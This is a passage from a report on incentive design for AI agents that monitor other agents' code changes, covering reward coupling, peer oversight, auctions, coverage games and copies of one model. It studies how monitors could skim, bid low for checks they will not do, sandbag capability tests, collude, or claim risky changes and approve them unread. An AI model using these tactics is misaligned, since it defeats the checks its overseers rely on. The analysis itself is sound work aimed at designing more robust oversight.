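The company can also do without a monitor and use two workers whose biases differ. In Proposition 8, Bergemann and colleagues consider two workers that both see θ and each take an action. The company wants both actions to equal θ. It doesn't know the biases b₁ and b₂, but it knows how they are related, so learning one would reveal the other. A higher bias in one worker must mean a lower bias in the other, and if one is unbiased, the other must be too.

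The company then bases each agent's reward on the difference between the two actions. There is a single Nash equilibrium, in which the actions are

a₁ = θ − (η/2)(b₂ − b₁)

a₂ = θ + (η/2)(b₂ − b₁)

The company chooses η, the coupling parameter. The smaller it is, the closer both actions are to θ.

Suppose that the biases are always equal and opposite. The reward is then a penalty for disagreement, equal to ½(1/η − 1) times the squared difference between the actions. With η = 0.1, the multiplier is 4.5. If the biases are 1 and −1, the penalty moves the agents' choices from θ + 1 and θ − 1 to θ + 0.1 and θ − 0.1. If the first agent moved any closer to the second, its loss from missing its preferred action would grow by more than its penalty would shrink. Without ever learning θ, the company reduces its total loss from 2 to 0.02.

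A penalty for disagreement only moves the agents' answers closer together, and they reach the right answer because their biases cancel. If the biases were really 1 and 0.5, the same penalty would leave the agents nearly in agreement but both badly wrong, with errors of about 0.78 and 0.73. Identical biases are worse, because the agents would agree perfectly and incur no penalty. This is a particular concern with copies of one model.

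If the biases aren't equal and opposite, the company needs a more complicated reward, based on an estimate of the biases from the disagreement. This estimate is sensitive to measurement error when η is small. At η = 0.1, a difference of 0.2 between the actions indicates a difference of 2 between the biases, so an error of 0.05 in measuring the actions shifts the estimate by 0.5. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the company doesn't know how the biases are related, which is surely the usual case for AI agents.

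### Making sure that several agents could prevent harm

A company that knows very little about its agents' biases can still control who makes which decision. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) study processes in which agents decide one after another. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point in the process, it had a strategy that would have prevented all harm whatever the others did. A process has *peer k-oversight* if every possible harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

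Their main example has three lakes and six factories. Each factory in turn must dump one load of pollutant into one of the two lakes it borders, and each lake borders four factories. The fish in a lake die if all four factories dump into it. If a single AI agent decides for all six factories, it can always spread the loads evenly, so one agent is responsible for any deaths and the process has 1-oversight.

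Now suppose three agents share the decisions. One controls factories 1 and 4, another 2 and 5, and the third 3 and 6. After the first three loads, either each lake has one load or one lake has two. If each has one, no lake can reach four. If one has two, only that lake is in danger, and it borders two of the remaining three factories. Different agents control those two factories, and either can save the fish by using the other lake. The process therefore has 2-oversight.

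Two agents can achieve the same thing. If one controls the first three factories and the other controls the last three, each can put one of its loads in each lake. The other agent can then add at most two to any lake, so the fish survive.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that this holds in general. If any division of the decisions gives k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. They number each decision point and each ending, giving harmful endings 0 and safe endings infinity. No step may lower the number by more than one, and every decision point must offer at least one step that doesn't lower it. If the process starts at k or higher, any path to harm must include a step from k to k − 1, another from k − 1 to k − 2, and so on down to 0. The company puts agent 1 in charge of the points numbered 1, agent 2 in charge of those numbered 2, and so on up to k. Each agent can then prevent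 harm alone by never taking a step that lowers the number. A fast algorithm finds such a division or shows that none exists. For example, no division gives 2-oversight when there are only three factories and the fish die after two loads.

The definition is useful for testing a company's review rules. Suppose a worker writes a change and two monitors review it in turn. If both must approve, any of the three agents could have kept out a flawed change, so the process has 3-oversight. If one approval is enough, the first monitor can let the flaw in before the second reviews it. Only the worker could then have prevented the harm for certain, so the process has 1-oversight even though it still has two reviewers.

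An agent that could prevent harm may not know how. In the formal model, a strategy assigns a move to every decision point, and the agent always knows which point it has reached. A weak monitor that can't recognise a security hole therefore still counts as responsible, because it could have rejected the change. This makes k-oversight least informative when the worker is much stronger than its monitors.

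A flawed monitor may also lack a reason to supervise a stronger agent. Mohsen and Naumov describe (k + 1)-oversight as a defence against k rogue agents that collude, since at least one agent outside the group could still prevent the harm. The defence works only if that agent acts, and the definition gives it no reason to. Three monitors that could each block a flawed change may all skim it, and each may be more inclined to skim because the other two could catch the flaw. The company could, however, use the definition to decide which agents to penalise afterwards, and penalise every agent that had the chance to prevent the harm instead of only the one that acted last.

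## Can auctions give the checking to the agents best placed to do it?

The company can use a rule such as k-oversight to work out how many monitors could stop a bad change, but it still has to choose the monitors. If it doesn't know which of them could do a given check most cheaply, it could find out by having them bid.

### An auction for one check

Suppose three monitors could check a change, at costs of 2, 5 and 9. In a *procurement auction*, bidders compete to sell a service. In the second-price version, the lowest bidder does the check and is paid the second-lowest bid. If all three monitors bid their costs, the first wins, is paid 5 and gains 3.

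Truthful bidding is best because a monitor's bid determines whether it wins, but not how much it receives if it does. Let m be the lowest bid among the other monitors. A monitor with cost c gains m − c if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it benefits from winning exactly when c is below m. Bidding c makes it win in just those cases, whatever the others bid. The monitor with cost 2 would still receive 5 if it bid 4, but if it bid 6, it would lose the auction and its gain of 3. The monitor with cost 5 could win by bidding 1, but it would receive 2 and end up 3 worse off.

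### Many checks at once

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule extends this to many checks. Albayaydh and Zhao trace it to papers by Vickrey (1961), Clarke (1971) and Groves (1973). The company picks the assignment with the lowest total reported cost. It then pays each winner the lowest total cost achievable without that winner, minus the other winners' costs in the chosen assignment.

Suppose there are two changes to check and each monitor can take one.

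| | Cost of checking payment code | Cost of checking database code |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 2 | 3 |
| Monitor B | 5 | 4 |
| Monitor C | 9 | 9 |

The cheapest assignment gives A the payment code and B the database code, for a total of 6. Without A, the cheapest total would be 13, and B's check costs 4, so A receives 9. A therefore gains 7, which is what its participation saves (13 − 6). A can't influence the 13, so it does best by reporting its true costs, which the company needs to find the assignment that is truly cheapest.

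The rule can be expensive. B also receives 9, so the company pays 18 for checks that cost 6. If it compensates the agents in computing time, that takes 18 of its 20 daily units. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025), a design for a market in which agents outsource tasks, notes that a VCG auctioneer may have to subsidise the market. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) reports this problem in a market where agents sell partly finished tasks to one another. When only one agent wanted to buy, it paid nothing under the second-price rule, so the platform had to cover the seller's payment, which was $0.88 in one case.

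Finding the cheapest assignment can also take too much computation. If checking two related changes together costs a monitor less than checking them separately, the company has to compare whole bundles of checks, and there are 10²⁰ ways to divide 20 checks among 10 monitors. Bhatt and colleagues note that task allocation is often NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. An approximate answer may not be good enough, because the argument for truthful bidding relied on the company finding the cheapest assignment.

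The rule also does little to prevent joint bidding. In the auction for one check, suppose the monitor with cost 5 agrees to bid 9. It would have lost anyway, and the winner now receives 9 instead of 5, so the two have an extra 4 to share. The loser has no reason to break the agreement, because it could win only by bidding below 2. If the winner were paid its own bid, it would have to bid almost 9 to receive as much, and its partner could then bid 8, win and gain 3.

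VCG may also work poorly for language models. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that it fails for agents whose preferences change with the prompt. For agents that look only a few steps ahead, the paper recommends mechanisms in which the best move is obvious at every step, such as the rising-price format that reduced bidding errors in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

### Low bids from monitors that skim

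A worse problem for oversight than any of these is that an auction can give the check to a monitor that won't do it. Suppose a fourth monitor joins the auction for one check and plans to approve the change without reading it. Its cost is 0, so it bids 0, wins and receives 2. The bid is truthful and the proof still holds, but the auction reveals only each monitor's cost of doing what it plans to do, whether or not that includes reading the change.

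An auction can therefore be worse than a lottery. If one of ten monitors skims, a lottery picks it one time in ten, but an auction picks it every time. Auditing the winner prevents this only if the expected penalty exceeds the cost of a careful reading.

### Scoring quality and paying for results

Buyers of roads and aircraft have a similar problem, and they often use *scoring auctions*, which rank bids on price and quality together. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) suggests basing an AI agent's quality score on how well its past predictions of success matched the results, its reputation on similar tasks, and how often a third party accepted its work. *Agora* (2026) describes a working version that ranks agents by their adjusted confidence minus a weighted cost. But if the company believed whatever monitors said about their own quality, the one that planned to skim could claim to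 be excellent.

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by paying for results in an auction that allocates questions to language models. A successful answer is worth V to the buyer, and each provider reports its chance of success p and its cost c. The provider with the highest score, Vp − c, wins. It receives V if the buyer's evaluator accepts the answer, and pays the runner-up's score H in either case.

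Applied to checks with V = 20, the scores might look like this.

| Monitor | Chance of success | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 5 | 13 |
| Quick | 0.6 | 2 | 10 |
| Idle | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |

The careful monitor wins and expects to gain 18 − 10 − 5 = 3. If the idle monitor claims to be certain of success, its score rises to 20 and it wins, but it expects to receive 2 and pay 13. The payment also gives the winner a reason to do the work, because a careful monitor that won and then idled would lose 8 on average.

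A monitor that fails owes the company money, so this only works if the monitor has money to lose. Chen, Xin and colleagues propose that each provider pay into a reserve beforehand. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a milder arrangement, in which a contract holds the payment until somebody verifies the work. It also warns that errors may be discovered long after a task is marked complete.

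Defining success is harder for a check than for an answer. If 5% of changes are flawed, an idle monitor that always reports "no fault found" is right 95% of the time. A careful monitor that finds 90% of flaws and raises no false alarms is right 99.5% of the time. With V at 20 and costs of 0 and 5, the idle monitor scores 19 and the careful one 14.9 when both report honestly, so the idle monitor wins. The careful monitor would win only if V exceeded 111. If the company instead based payment on a sample in which half the changes contained planted faults, a V of 12 would be enough, provided the monitors couldn't recognise the sample.

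The evaluator may also be wrong. Chen, Xin and colleagues prove that providers still do best by reporting honestly, but what they report is their chance of satisfying the evaluator. If it favours long reports, monitors that write long reports will have higher scores. The expected loss of value is at most

2VL(M₁ + M₂)

where M₁ and M₂ measure the typical size of the evaluator's and the providers' errors, and L is how steeply the chance of success can change with ability. For the standard logistic curve, L is ¼. With V = 20 and both errors at 0.2, the loss is at most 4. That is a lot in their simulated market, where the best provider's score was 5.25.

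In tests with 11 older models on six benchmarks, the auction had the best trade-off between cost and quality on all six, although its lead over the best central router was sometimes tiny (0.8968 against 0.8965 on one). Small trained predictors made the bids, so the tests don't show whether language models would bid honestly. The buyer also still has to check the answers, which is the work the company wants to delegate.

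### Skills that agents can hide but not fake

The company could test monitors first and let only the able ones compete, rather than rely on bids. But an able monitor can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Bergemann and colleagues work out when such tests are useful.

Their model resembles the earlier example of an agent that prefers to add more servers than the company needs. Here, agents also differ in ability, meaning the largest number of servers they can add, and the company knows how bias varies with ability. The company tests the agent and then sets a cap that depends on the score.

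An agent with bias b should have a cap of 1 − b, in hundreds of servers. When a cap c binds, the right number lies between c − b and 1. The best cap is the midpoint of that range, so c must equal 1 − b.

Suppose a weak agent can add at most 80 servers and a strong one 100. If the weak agent's bias is 0.4 and the strong one's is 0.1, the company wants to cap the weak agent at 60 and the strong one at 90. The strong agent gets the higher cap by showing its skill, which the weak one can't imitate, so the company does as well as if it had known everything from the start.

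If the biases are swapped, so that the strong agent is the more biased one, the company would like to let the weak agent add all 80 servers it can manage and cap the strong one at 60. But the strong agent would fail the test on purpose to get the looser limit. If an agent is equally likely to be weak or strong, the company's best option is to cap both at about 71, which it could have done without a test. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, across a continuous range of abilities, asking about ability works perfectly when more able agents are better aligned and is useless when they are worse aligned. If bias rises and then falls with ability, the best policy sets the same limit for a middle group and a looser one for the most able agents.

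In practice, a company that wants honest scores should never restrict an agent for scoring high. Developers' safety policies often do so for a good reason, since more capable models can do more harm. But Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A company could safely reserve important checks for monitors that prove their skill only if it had reason to think that skilled monitors also deserve more trust. The theoretical model assumes that the relationship between skill and bias is known, and finding it out may be the harder part.

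### Which monitor for which worker

Even with honest information about ability, it isn't obvious who should check whom. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models a principal who chooses both the size of a team and its rewards. Only the best team size depends on the environment, so projects should differ in how many agents they get but not in what each agent earns. This still holds when a supervisory agent manages the team. If supervisors and workers vary in quality, Ray finds it efficient to match the best supervisors with the best workers.

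The result about team size fits Anthropic's practice of sending more reviewers to complex changes. The matching result may not carry over to catching flaws. Suppose two workers each submit 100 changes, of which 10 are flawed for one worker and 2 for the other, and that one monitor finds 90% of flaws and another finds 60%. Assigning the better monitor to the worse worker catches 10.2 flaws on average, and the opposite assignment catches 7.8. Ray's matching would make more sense if the best workers had the riskiest tasks or made mistakes that only the best monitor could find.

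*Monitoring Teams* (2024), an economics paper, studies which workers to monitor together when the principal sees only each group's joint performance. It recommends groups of equal size that mix different kinds of worker. When the principal's choice of groups is constrained, it recommends closer monitoring of workers who find effort more burdensome. This is consistent with Ray, who matches workers with supervisors rather than with one another.

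A monitor's quality also depends on how the company uses it. In 2026, *No One Monitor Fits All* compared five models under five monitoring strategies on two types of task, and no strategy was best throughout. GPT-5 did well just by reading the record of what an agent had done. GPT-4o's AUC rose by 0.31 under "blind debate", in which the judge sees only the debaters' arguments, not the record. AUC is the chance that a monitor rates a random bad run as more suspicious than a random good one, so this is a very large gain. Weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini gained less whatever the strategy. A single quality score for each monitor would hide these differences, so an auction would work better if it scored each model and strategy together, separately for each kind of task.

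### Markets for work

Researchers have built quite a few markets for language-model agents, but the ones described here all auction work rather than checking. The closest to an auction for checking is a scenario in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), in which agents that execute currency trades bid a completion time and a promised accuracy, backed by a deposit. The compliance agents in that scenario claim their checks without bidding.

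Auctions have performed well in some experiments. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents bid by submitting plans, and the system weighs each plan's expected value against its cost. Compared with always using the largest agent, this raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points and cut spending by 42% on search tasks, and raised accuracy by 2.7 points and cut spending by 25% on coding. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid for the right to act, pay one another and go bankrupt if they earn too little. A population of weak agents outperformed stronger single models in mathematics, finance and other fields. The risk of bankruptcy makes an agent's balance matter from one task to the next, whereas most model sessions have no lasting balance.

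Bhatt and colleagues found that letting agents outsource work cut costs by 20.3% on 240 real tasks. The saving fell to 1.9% when the system no longer made occasional random choices, so most of it depended on those choices rather than on the system's estimates of which agent was cheapest.

Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to predict their success on 93 programming tasks and used the predictions to calculate bids. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6% of the tasks, but Gemini had predicted 92.9% on average and GPT-5.2 only 63.2%. Each model bid against a random price limit of up to $1, with a $2 penalty for failure. Leaving out computing costs, a model that expects to succeed with probability p breaks even at a price of 2(1 − p)/p. At the average predictions, that is about $0.15 for Gemini and $1.16 for GPT-5.2. Although the two models solved the same share of tasks, Gemini won 84.6%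 of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

Overconfidence would be a serious problem in an auction for checks, since the most overconfident monitor would tend to win. When the models were told their past success rates, their predictions improved but their profits hardly changed. In a live trial on 50 tasks, a market of six models solved 29, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 alone. When Fradkin and Krishnan ran the market again, it solved 23, and a setup in which a single model assigned the tasks solved 27. The market's two runs differed by six tasks, so the differences between methods are too small to rank them. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, a follow-up by one of the two, reports instead that having a frontier model manage other models worked worse than letting them compete, and cost four times as much.

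### How much a simpler auction loses

In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays its own bid. Bidders don't have to trust the auctioneer to report the second-highest bid honestly, but each has a reason to bid less than its value, so the agent that values the task most may lose. If an agent that values a task at 10 bids 7 and one that values it at 8 bids 7.5, the second agent wins and a fifth of the possible value is lost.

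The price of anarchy limits how bad this can get. In any equilibrium, the winner's value averages at least 1 − 1/e of the best available, or about 63%. This is because an agent with value v could draw its bid b at random between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, with density 1/(v − b). If the highest rival bid is p, this earns the agent at least (1 − 1/e)v − p on average, so in equilibrium it must earn at least that much. The auctioneer collects at least p. For the agent with the highest value, then, the agents' gains and the auctioneer's revenue, which together equal the winner's value, average at least (1 − 1/e)v. If the agents' values are statistically independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², or about 86%, as Jin and Lu proved in 2023.

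Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, show that the guarantee improves when the best agents are close rivals. Suppose the second-best agent's value is always at least a share α of the average best value. The winning bid can't fall below that level, because the runner-up would outbid it. The auction therefore secures α, and the usual argument recovers 63% of the rest, which gives

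(1 − 1/e) + α/e

At α = 0.5, the guarantee is 82%. When rivalry sometimes fails, a high guarantee requires more rivals. If several agents reach 90% of the average best value at least 90% of the time, the guarantee is 63% with two such agents, 74% with four and 84% with 16.

In simulations with 110 models and more than 30,000 prompts, the auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible value, and 98.8% when Trivedi and colleagues deliberately looked for a bad equilibrium. Sending every prompt to the single best model achieved 78.1%. Competition among the strongest bidders mattered more than the number of bidders. A group with one strong generalist and three weak specialists lost 5.1% of the value in a bad equilibrium, while a comparable group with two generalists lost 0.8%. Copies of one model would be very close rivals, but only if they bid against one another. A company with too few competing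 bidders could enter its own monitor that always bids its true value. If that monitor were worth 70% of the best on average, the auction would be guaranteed to achieve at least 89% of the best possible value.

An algorithm calculated these bids, so the 99.2% is what competent bidders would achieve, and language models may not bid competently. A more important problem for oversight is that "value" here means an agent's expected reward minus its costs, and Trivedi and colleagues assume that agents profit only by serving the user. A monitor that can satisfy the evaluator without reading the work it checks earns the full reward at almost no cost. It therefore has the highest value, and a perfectly efficient auction would give it every check.

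## How much is lost when agents choose for themselves what to check?

An auction needs bids, payments and somebody to run it. The company could instead publish the day's 100 changes and let each monitor pick what to check. Every monitor might then leave a risky change for the others to check, or they might all pick the same change.

### Waiting for somebody else

Suppose the company rewards its monitors as a team. Each gains 10 if at least one of them checks a risky change, and any monitor that checks it loses 1. A lone monitor would always check. Two or more face the *volunteer's dilemma*, in which everyone gains if somebody acts, but each would prefer that somebody else do it.

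Let b be the benefit, c the cost, n the number of monitors and q the probability that each one skips the check. A monitor's own check makes a difference only if all the others skip, which has probability qⁿ⁻¹. In an equilibrium where all the monitors behave alike, checking and skipping must be equally good, so

b × qⁿ⁻¹ = c

The chance that nobody checks is qⁿ, which equals q × c/b. As the group grows, each monitor becomes more likely to skip, so q rises towards 1 and the chance that nobody checks rises towards c/b, which is 10% here.

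| Monitors | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 11% | 8.9% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 2.3 |

With 100 monitors, the company uses more than two checks on average and still misses the change one time in ten. Doubling the team bonus would halve the miss rate. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the same game to bystanders who could rescue an injured person. The chance of a rescue also levels off below 100% as the crowd grows.

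People do somewhat better than this. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments typically do not find that larger groups fail more often. An AI monitor that calculates and plays the equilibrium could therefore be a worse volunteer than a person.

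Weesie and Franzen predicted in 1998 that people would volunteer more often if the volunteers split the work than if each had to do all of it, but that larger groups would still volunteer too little. A larger group can be an advantage if a single check may fail. In the model in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, effort makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and adding people can then raise or lower the group's chance of succeeding.

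A much simpler remedy is for the company to name one monitor for each change. If that monitor always checks, the others have no reason to, and the named monitor has no reason to stop, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. It takes one check per change and misses nothing. A public queue works too. If the monitors decide in a fixed order and each can see whether an earlier one has checked, the last in line will check whenever nobody else has.

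### Two monitors and two files

Individual credit gives each monitor a reason to check something, but not necessarily what its colleagues have left unchecked. Suppose two monitors each choose one of two files to review. Reviewing the first is worth 10 to the company, and reviewing the second is worth 4. A second review of the same file adds nothing.

| | Credit under equal sharing | Credit for added value |
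|---|---|---|
| Both review the first file | 5 each | 0 each |
| One reviews each file | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 |

If monitors that review the same file share the credit equally, both pick the first file, because half of 10 is more than 4, and the company gets 10 of a possible 14. If each monitor is instead credited with the value it adds (the total with its review minus the total without it), a monitor that duplicates a review gets no credit. The two then review different files and the company gets all 14, as long as they can settle who takes which file. That may be harder for copies of one model.

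### Why the loss is at most half

Vetta (2002) proved in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies* that in a broad class of problems like this one, every Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible value. Gairing (2010) gives conditions in *Covering Games* under which this bound applies when agents choose what to cover: a sole reviewer gets full credit for a file, the credit per reviewer never rises as more join, and the credits for a file never add up to more than its value. Equal sharing and added-value credit both meet these conditions.

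For the proof, let V be the value of the files that monitors review in some equilibrium, and let B be the value under the best assignment. If one monitor alone switched to the files it would review under the best assignment, it would get full credit for any that nobody currently reviews. In equilibrium it can't gain by switching, so it must already earn at least the value of those unreviewed files.

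Summing this over all the monitors shows that together they earn at least the total value of the files that the best assignment covers and the equilibrium misses, which is at least B − V. Their credits add up to at most V, so V is at least B − V, which means V is at least half of B.

Equal sharing can come very close to that limit. Suppose each of 20 monitors can choose either a file worth 20 or one of 19 files worth just under 1 each. If all 20 pick the large file, each earns 1 and would earn less by switching. The company gets 20, about 51% of the nearly 39 it could get if the monitors covered every file.

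### Better ways to share credit

Added-value credit can also lead to poor assignments. Suppose monitor A can review a database file worth 10 or a payment file worth 9, and monitor B can review the same database file or a trivial file worth 1. In the best assignment, A takes the payment file and B takes the database file, for a total of 19. But if A has the database file and B has the trivial one, the company gets only 11, and neither monitor will switch, because A would drop from 10 to 9 and B would earn nothing by duplicating A's review.

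Rewarding each monitor with the total value of all reviewed files doesn't help, because either monitor would lower the total from 11 to 10 by moving alone. So monitors can get stuck even when they want exactly what the company wants. Equal sharing does solve this case. B joins A on the database file for a credit of 5. A's credit also falls to 5, so A moves to the payment file.

The rule with the best guarantee therefore gives some credit for a second review, but less than half. Write f(j) for the share of a file's value that each of its j reviewers receives. Gairing shows that a rule guarantees at least 1/(1 + χ) of the best value, where χ is the largest value that

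j × f(j) − f(j + 1)

takes for any j. Too much credit for a crowd raises the first term, and too little for a newcomer lowers the second. For added-value credit, χ is 1, and for equal sharing it approaches 1 as the crowd grows, so both guarantee only a half. Gairing's rule keeps the expression at about 0.58 throughout, which guarantees 1 − 1/e, or 63%. No rule based only on the number of reviewers can guarantee more when that number has no limit.

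*Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) lists the shares for up to ten reviewers. A sole reviewer gets 1, two get 0.418 each, three get 0.254 each, and ten get 0.065 each. The paper also proves a trade-off between the worst and best equilibria. Any rule that guarantees 63% of the best assignment's value in the worst equilibrium has cases where even the best equilibrium reaches only 63%. If a rule always makes the best assignment an equilibrium, its worst equilibrium can fall to half.

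The two-file example shows this drawback. Under Gairing's rule, a monitor that shares the first file gets 4.18, still slightly more than the 4 it would get from the second. Both monitors therefore stay on the first file, and the company again gets 10 out of a possible 14.

Giving each monitor a little more information removes the trade-off. In a scheme by Ramaswamy and colleagues, each monitor learns, roughly, the value of the best file that nobody is reviewing, including files that only other monitors can review. If the monitor could itself take a file at least that valuable, it gets added-value credit, which encourages it to leave crowded files. Otherwise it gets credit under Gairing's rule, so it may join another monitor's file and prompt that monitor to switch to the neglected one. The scheme guarantees 63% in the worst equilibrium and also makes the best assignment an equilibrium. In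 both small examples, the monitors reach the best assignment.

The 63% is also the most that any fast method of central planning can guarantee when monitors take whole bundles of files, unless P = NP. If each monitor takes only one file, and the company knows what each file is worth and who can review it, the company may do better by assigning the files itself, because a computer can find the best assignment quickly. Letting monitors choose makes more sense when they know these things and the company doesn't.

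### When one check is not enough

A second check can still add value if the first can miss a flaw. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, study this case in a model of vehicles assigned to targets. If each check succeeds with probability 0.8, a file worth 10 yields 8 on average from one check and 9.6 from two. With up to ten agents, equal sharing guarantees 57% of the best possible value, added-value credit guarantees 56%, and the best rule guarantees 69%.

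Typical results are better than the guarantees. In 100,000 random cases with ten agents, the lowest shares that Paccagnan and Marden found were 74%, 72% and 80% respectively. Each agent in these tests had only two options, so harder cases may exist. In a separate test, 100 agents that took turns revising their choices settled into an equilibrium within 11 rounds. The guarantee for equal sharing also covers the average results of many simple learning methods, so it can apply to agents that never settle.

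A different bound applies if the monitors divide up computing time rather than files. In the Kelly game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, Yao and colleagues cite a proof that selfish bidding achieves at least three quarters of the best possible total value. Suppose one monitor would produce 1 unit of value from a full day's computing time, and each of many small monitors would produce half a unit from it. Giving the first monitor all the time would produce the most value. But that monitor limits its bid, because a higher bid raises the price of all the time it buys. In equilibrium it gets half the time and produces ½ unit, while the small monitors together produce ¼, so the total is exactly three quarters of the best possible value.

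### Monitors that cannot see one another's choices

The 63% guarantee assumes that every monitor can see what all the others are reviewing. Singh and Brown (2026) show in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* that if even one monitor's choice is hidden from one other monitor, no reward rule can guarantee more than 50%.

If κ of the n monitors cannot see anyone else's choices, the guarantee is at most 1/(1 + κ), or 1/n if that is larger. Suppose four such monitors can each review either a payment file worth 10 or a file of their own worth just under 10. All four pick the payment file. A fifth monitor sees their choices but can review only the payment file, so it adds nothing. The company gets 10, when the best assignment would have given it almost 50. No reward rule could prevent this, because the four monitors would act the same way whether or not the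 others were there.

This is a realistic problem for AI agents, since each normally works in its own context window. A shared list of claimed files easily fixes it, and the list doesn't have to be perfect. Singh and Brown show that added-value credit still guarantees half as long as at least one monitor in every pair can see the other's choice. Monitors that choose one after another and see all earlier choices meet this condition.

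Hidden choices also do less damage when repeated checks remain useful. In one numerical example, where the value of checking a file keeps growing with the number of checks, the guarantee stays above half even if no monitor can see any other's choices.

Sometimes several checks are worth more together than separately, for instance if a security hole shows up only when many monitors test the same system at once. Singh and Brown prove that the best guarantee in such cases is a fraction n/w(n) of the best possible result, where w(n) is the value of n joint checks relative to one, whether or not monitors can see one another's choices. If value grows with the square of the number of checks, 20 monitors are guaranteed only a twentieth of the best result, because each may stay on its own file rather than be the first to leave it.

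### What a few malicious monitors can do

The bounds also assume that monitors review every file they claim. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer introduced the *price of malice* in 2006 to measure how much worse an equilibrium among selfish agents becomes when other agents only want to do damage. For reviews, it compares the worst equilibrium value with and without malicious monitors.

Suppose 20 monitors each choose one of 100 changes to review. Two changes are worth 50 each and the rest are worth 1. Under added-value credit, honest monitors review both valuable changes and 18 others, for a total of 118. If two of the monitors are malicious, they can claim the two valuable changes and approve them unread. The honest monitors would get no credit for a second review, so they review 18 small changes instead. The total falls to 18, a loss of 85% caused by a tenth of the monitors.

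Equal sharing does much better here because all the honest monitors choose the two valuable changes, where each still earns 5. This duplication is wasteful, but it means the company gets 100 whether or not two monitors are malicious.

The company can have most of both benefits if it rewards limited duplication. Suppose a sole reviewer gets full credit, two or three reviewers each get a tenth of the change's value, and nobody gets credit if a fourth joins. Three monitors then settle on each valuable change. If all 20 are honest, the company gets 114. If two are malicious, the total never falls below 112, because they can't fill all three places on either change. Three malicious monitors could fill all the places on one change, so the company has to guess how many might be malicious. It could also refuse to count a file as reviewed until the monitor produces evidence, such as the planted fault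 it should have found.

Hiding the list of claims would stop malicious monitors from scaring others away, but it would bring back the losses that Singh and Brown describe.

### Is half of the best good enough?

When monitors are honest, the argument behind Vetta's bound also limits the value of any single file they miss. This matters if one missed fault could be ruinous, because the half of the value that isn't guaranteed might contain that fault. If a file goes unreviewed, every monitor that could have taken it must already receive at least as much credit as the file is worth. Suppose all 20 monitors could review it. Their credits add up to at most V, so the monitor with the least credit has at most V/20, and the file can't be worth more than that. This limit applies only to risks the monitors can see, and they may still neglect many small ones.

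This protection is weaker if only one monitor has the skill to review a file, since that monitor may be busy with something slightly more valuable. It disappears if a malicious monitor claims the file and the others get no credit for a second look.

How much is lost also depends on the values the company assigns to reviews. Suppose a change looks routine, so the company values reviewing it at 1, but it contains a flaw that would cause a loss of 1,000. The monitors could achieve 100% of the best possible total by the company's values and never open that change. A better reward rule can't correct this, so the company would still need to check some changes at random.

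When the company knows a change is dangerous, it should assign monitors to review it rather than let agents choose what to check, and it should probably assign more than one. If each review catches 80% of flaws, a flaw that would cause a loss of 1,000 still carries an expected loss of 200 after one review. A second review cuts this to 40, but only if the two monitors' mistakes are independent.

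## What changes when the agents are copies of one model?

Two monitors are most likely to miss the same flaw when they run on the same model weights. Such *copies* may have different instructions, files and memories, but they share a *policy*, the rule that assigns a probability to each action an agent might take, given what it sees. If a company runs 100 sessions of one coding model and uses 10 more sessions of it to review the work, all 110 agents share the same policy.

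Nash equilibrium can be the wrong test for copies of one model, because it checks whether one agent would gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. If one copy would break a rule in some situation, the other copies would probably break it in that situation too. A designer using the test may therefore rule out a bad outcome because a single agent would gain by deviating from it, even though no copy will deviate by itself. The designer may also accept a scheme that no single agent can cheat but that copies can cheat together.

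Copies of one model do not automatically share a goal. Two copies that each try to maximise their own score are rivals. Because models generate text partly at random, copies can also act differently on identical input. How they behave depends partly on what each concludes from the other being a copy.

### Does one copy's choice settle the others'?

Philosophers have debated for decades how copies should treat each other, using examples of people with perfect doubles. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her psychological twin, in separate rooms, who must each cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

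Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what her act would cause. Her choice can't affect her twin's, and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so she defects. Under *evidential decision theory*, she picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. She cooperates, because her cooperating suggests that the twin is cooperating too. Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, under which she asks what output of her decision procedure would be best. The same procedure is running in both rooms, so she cooperates.

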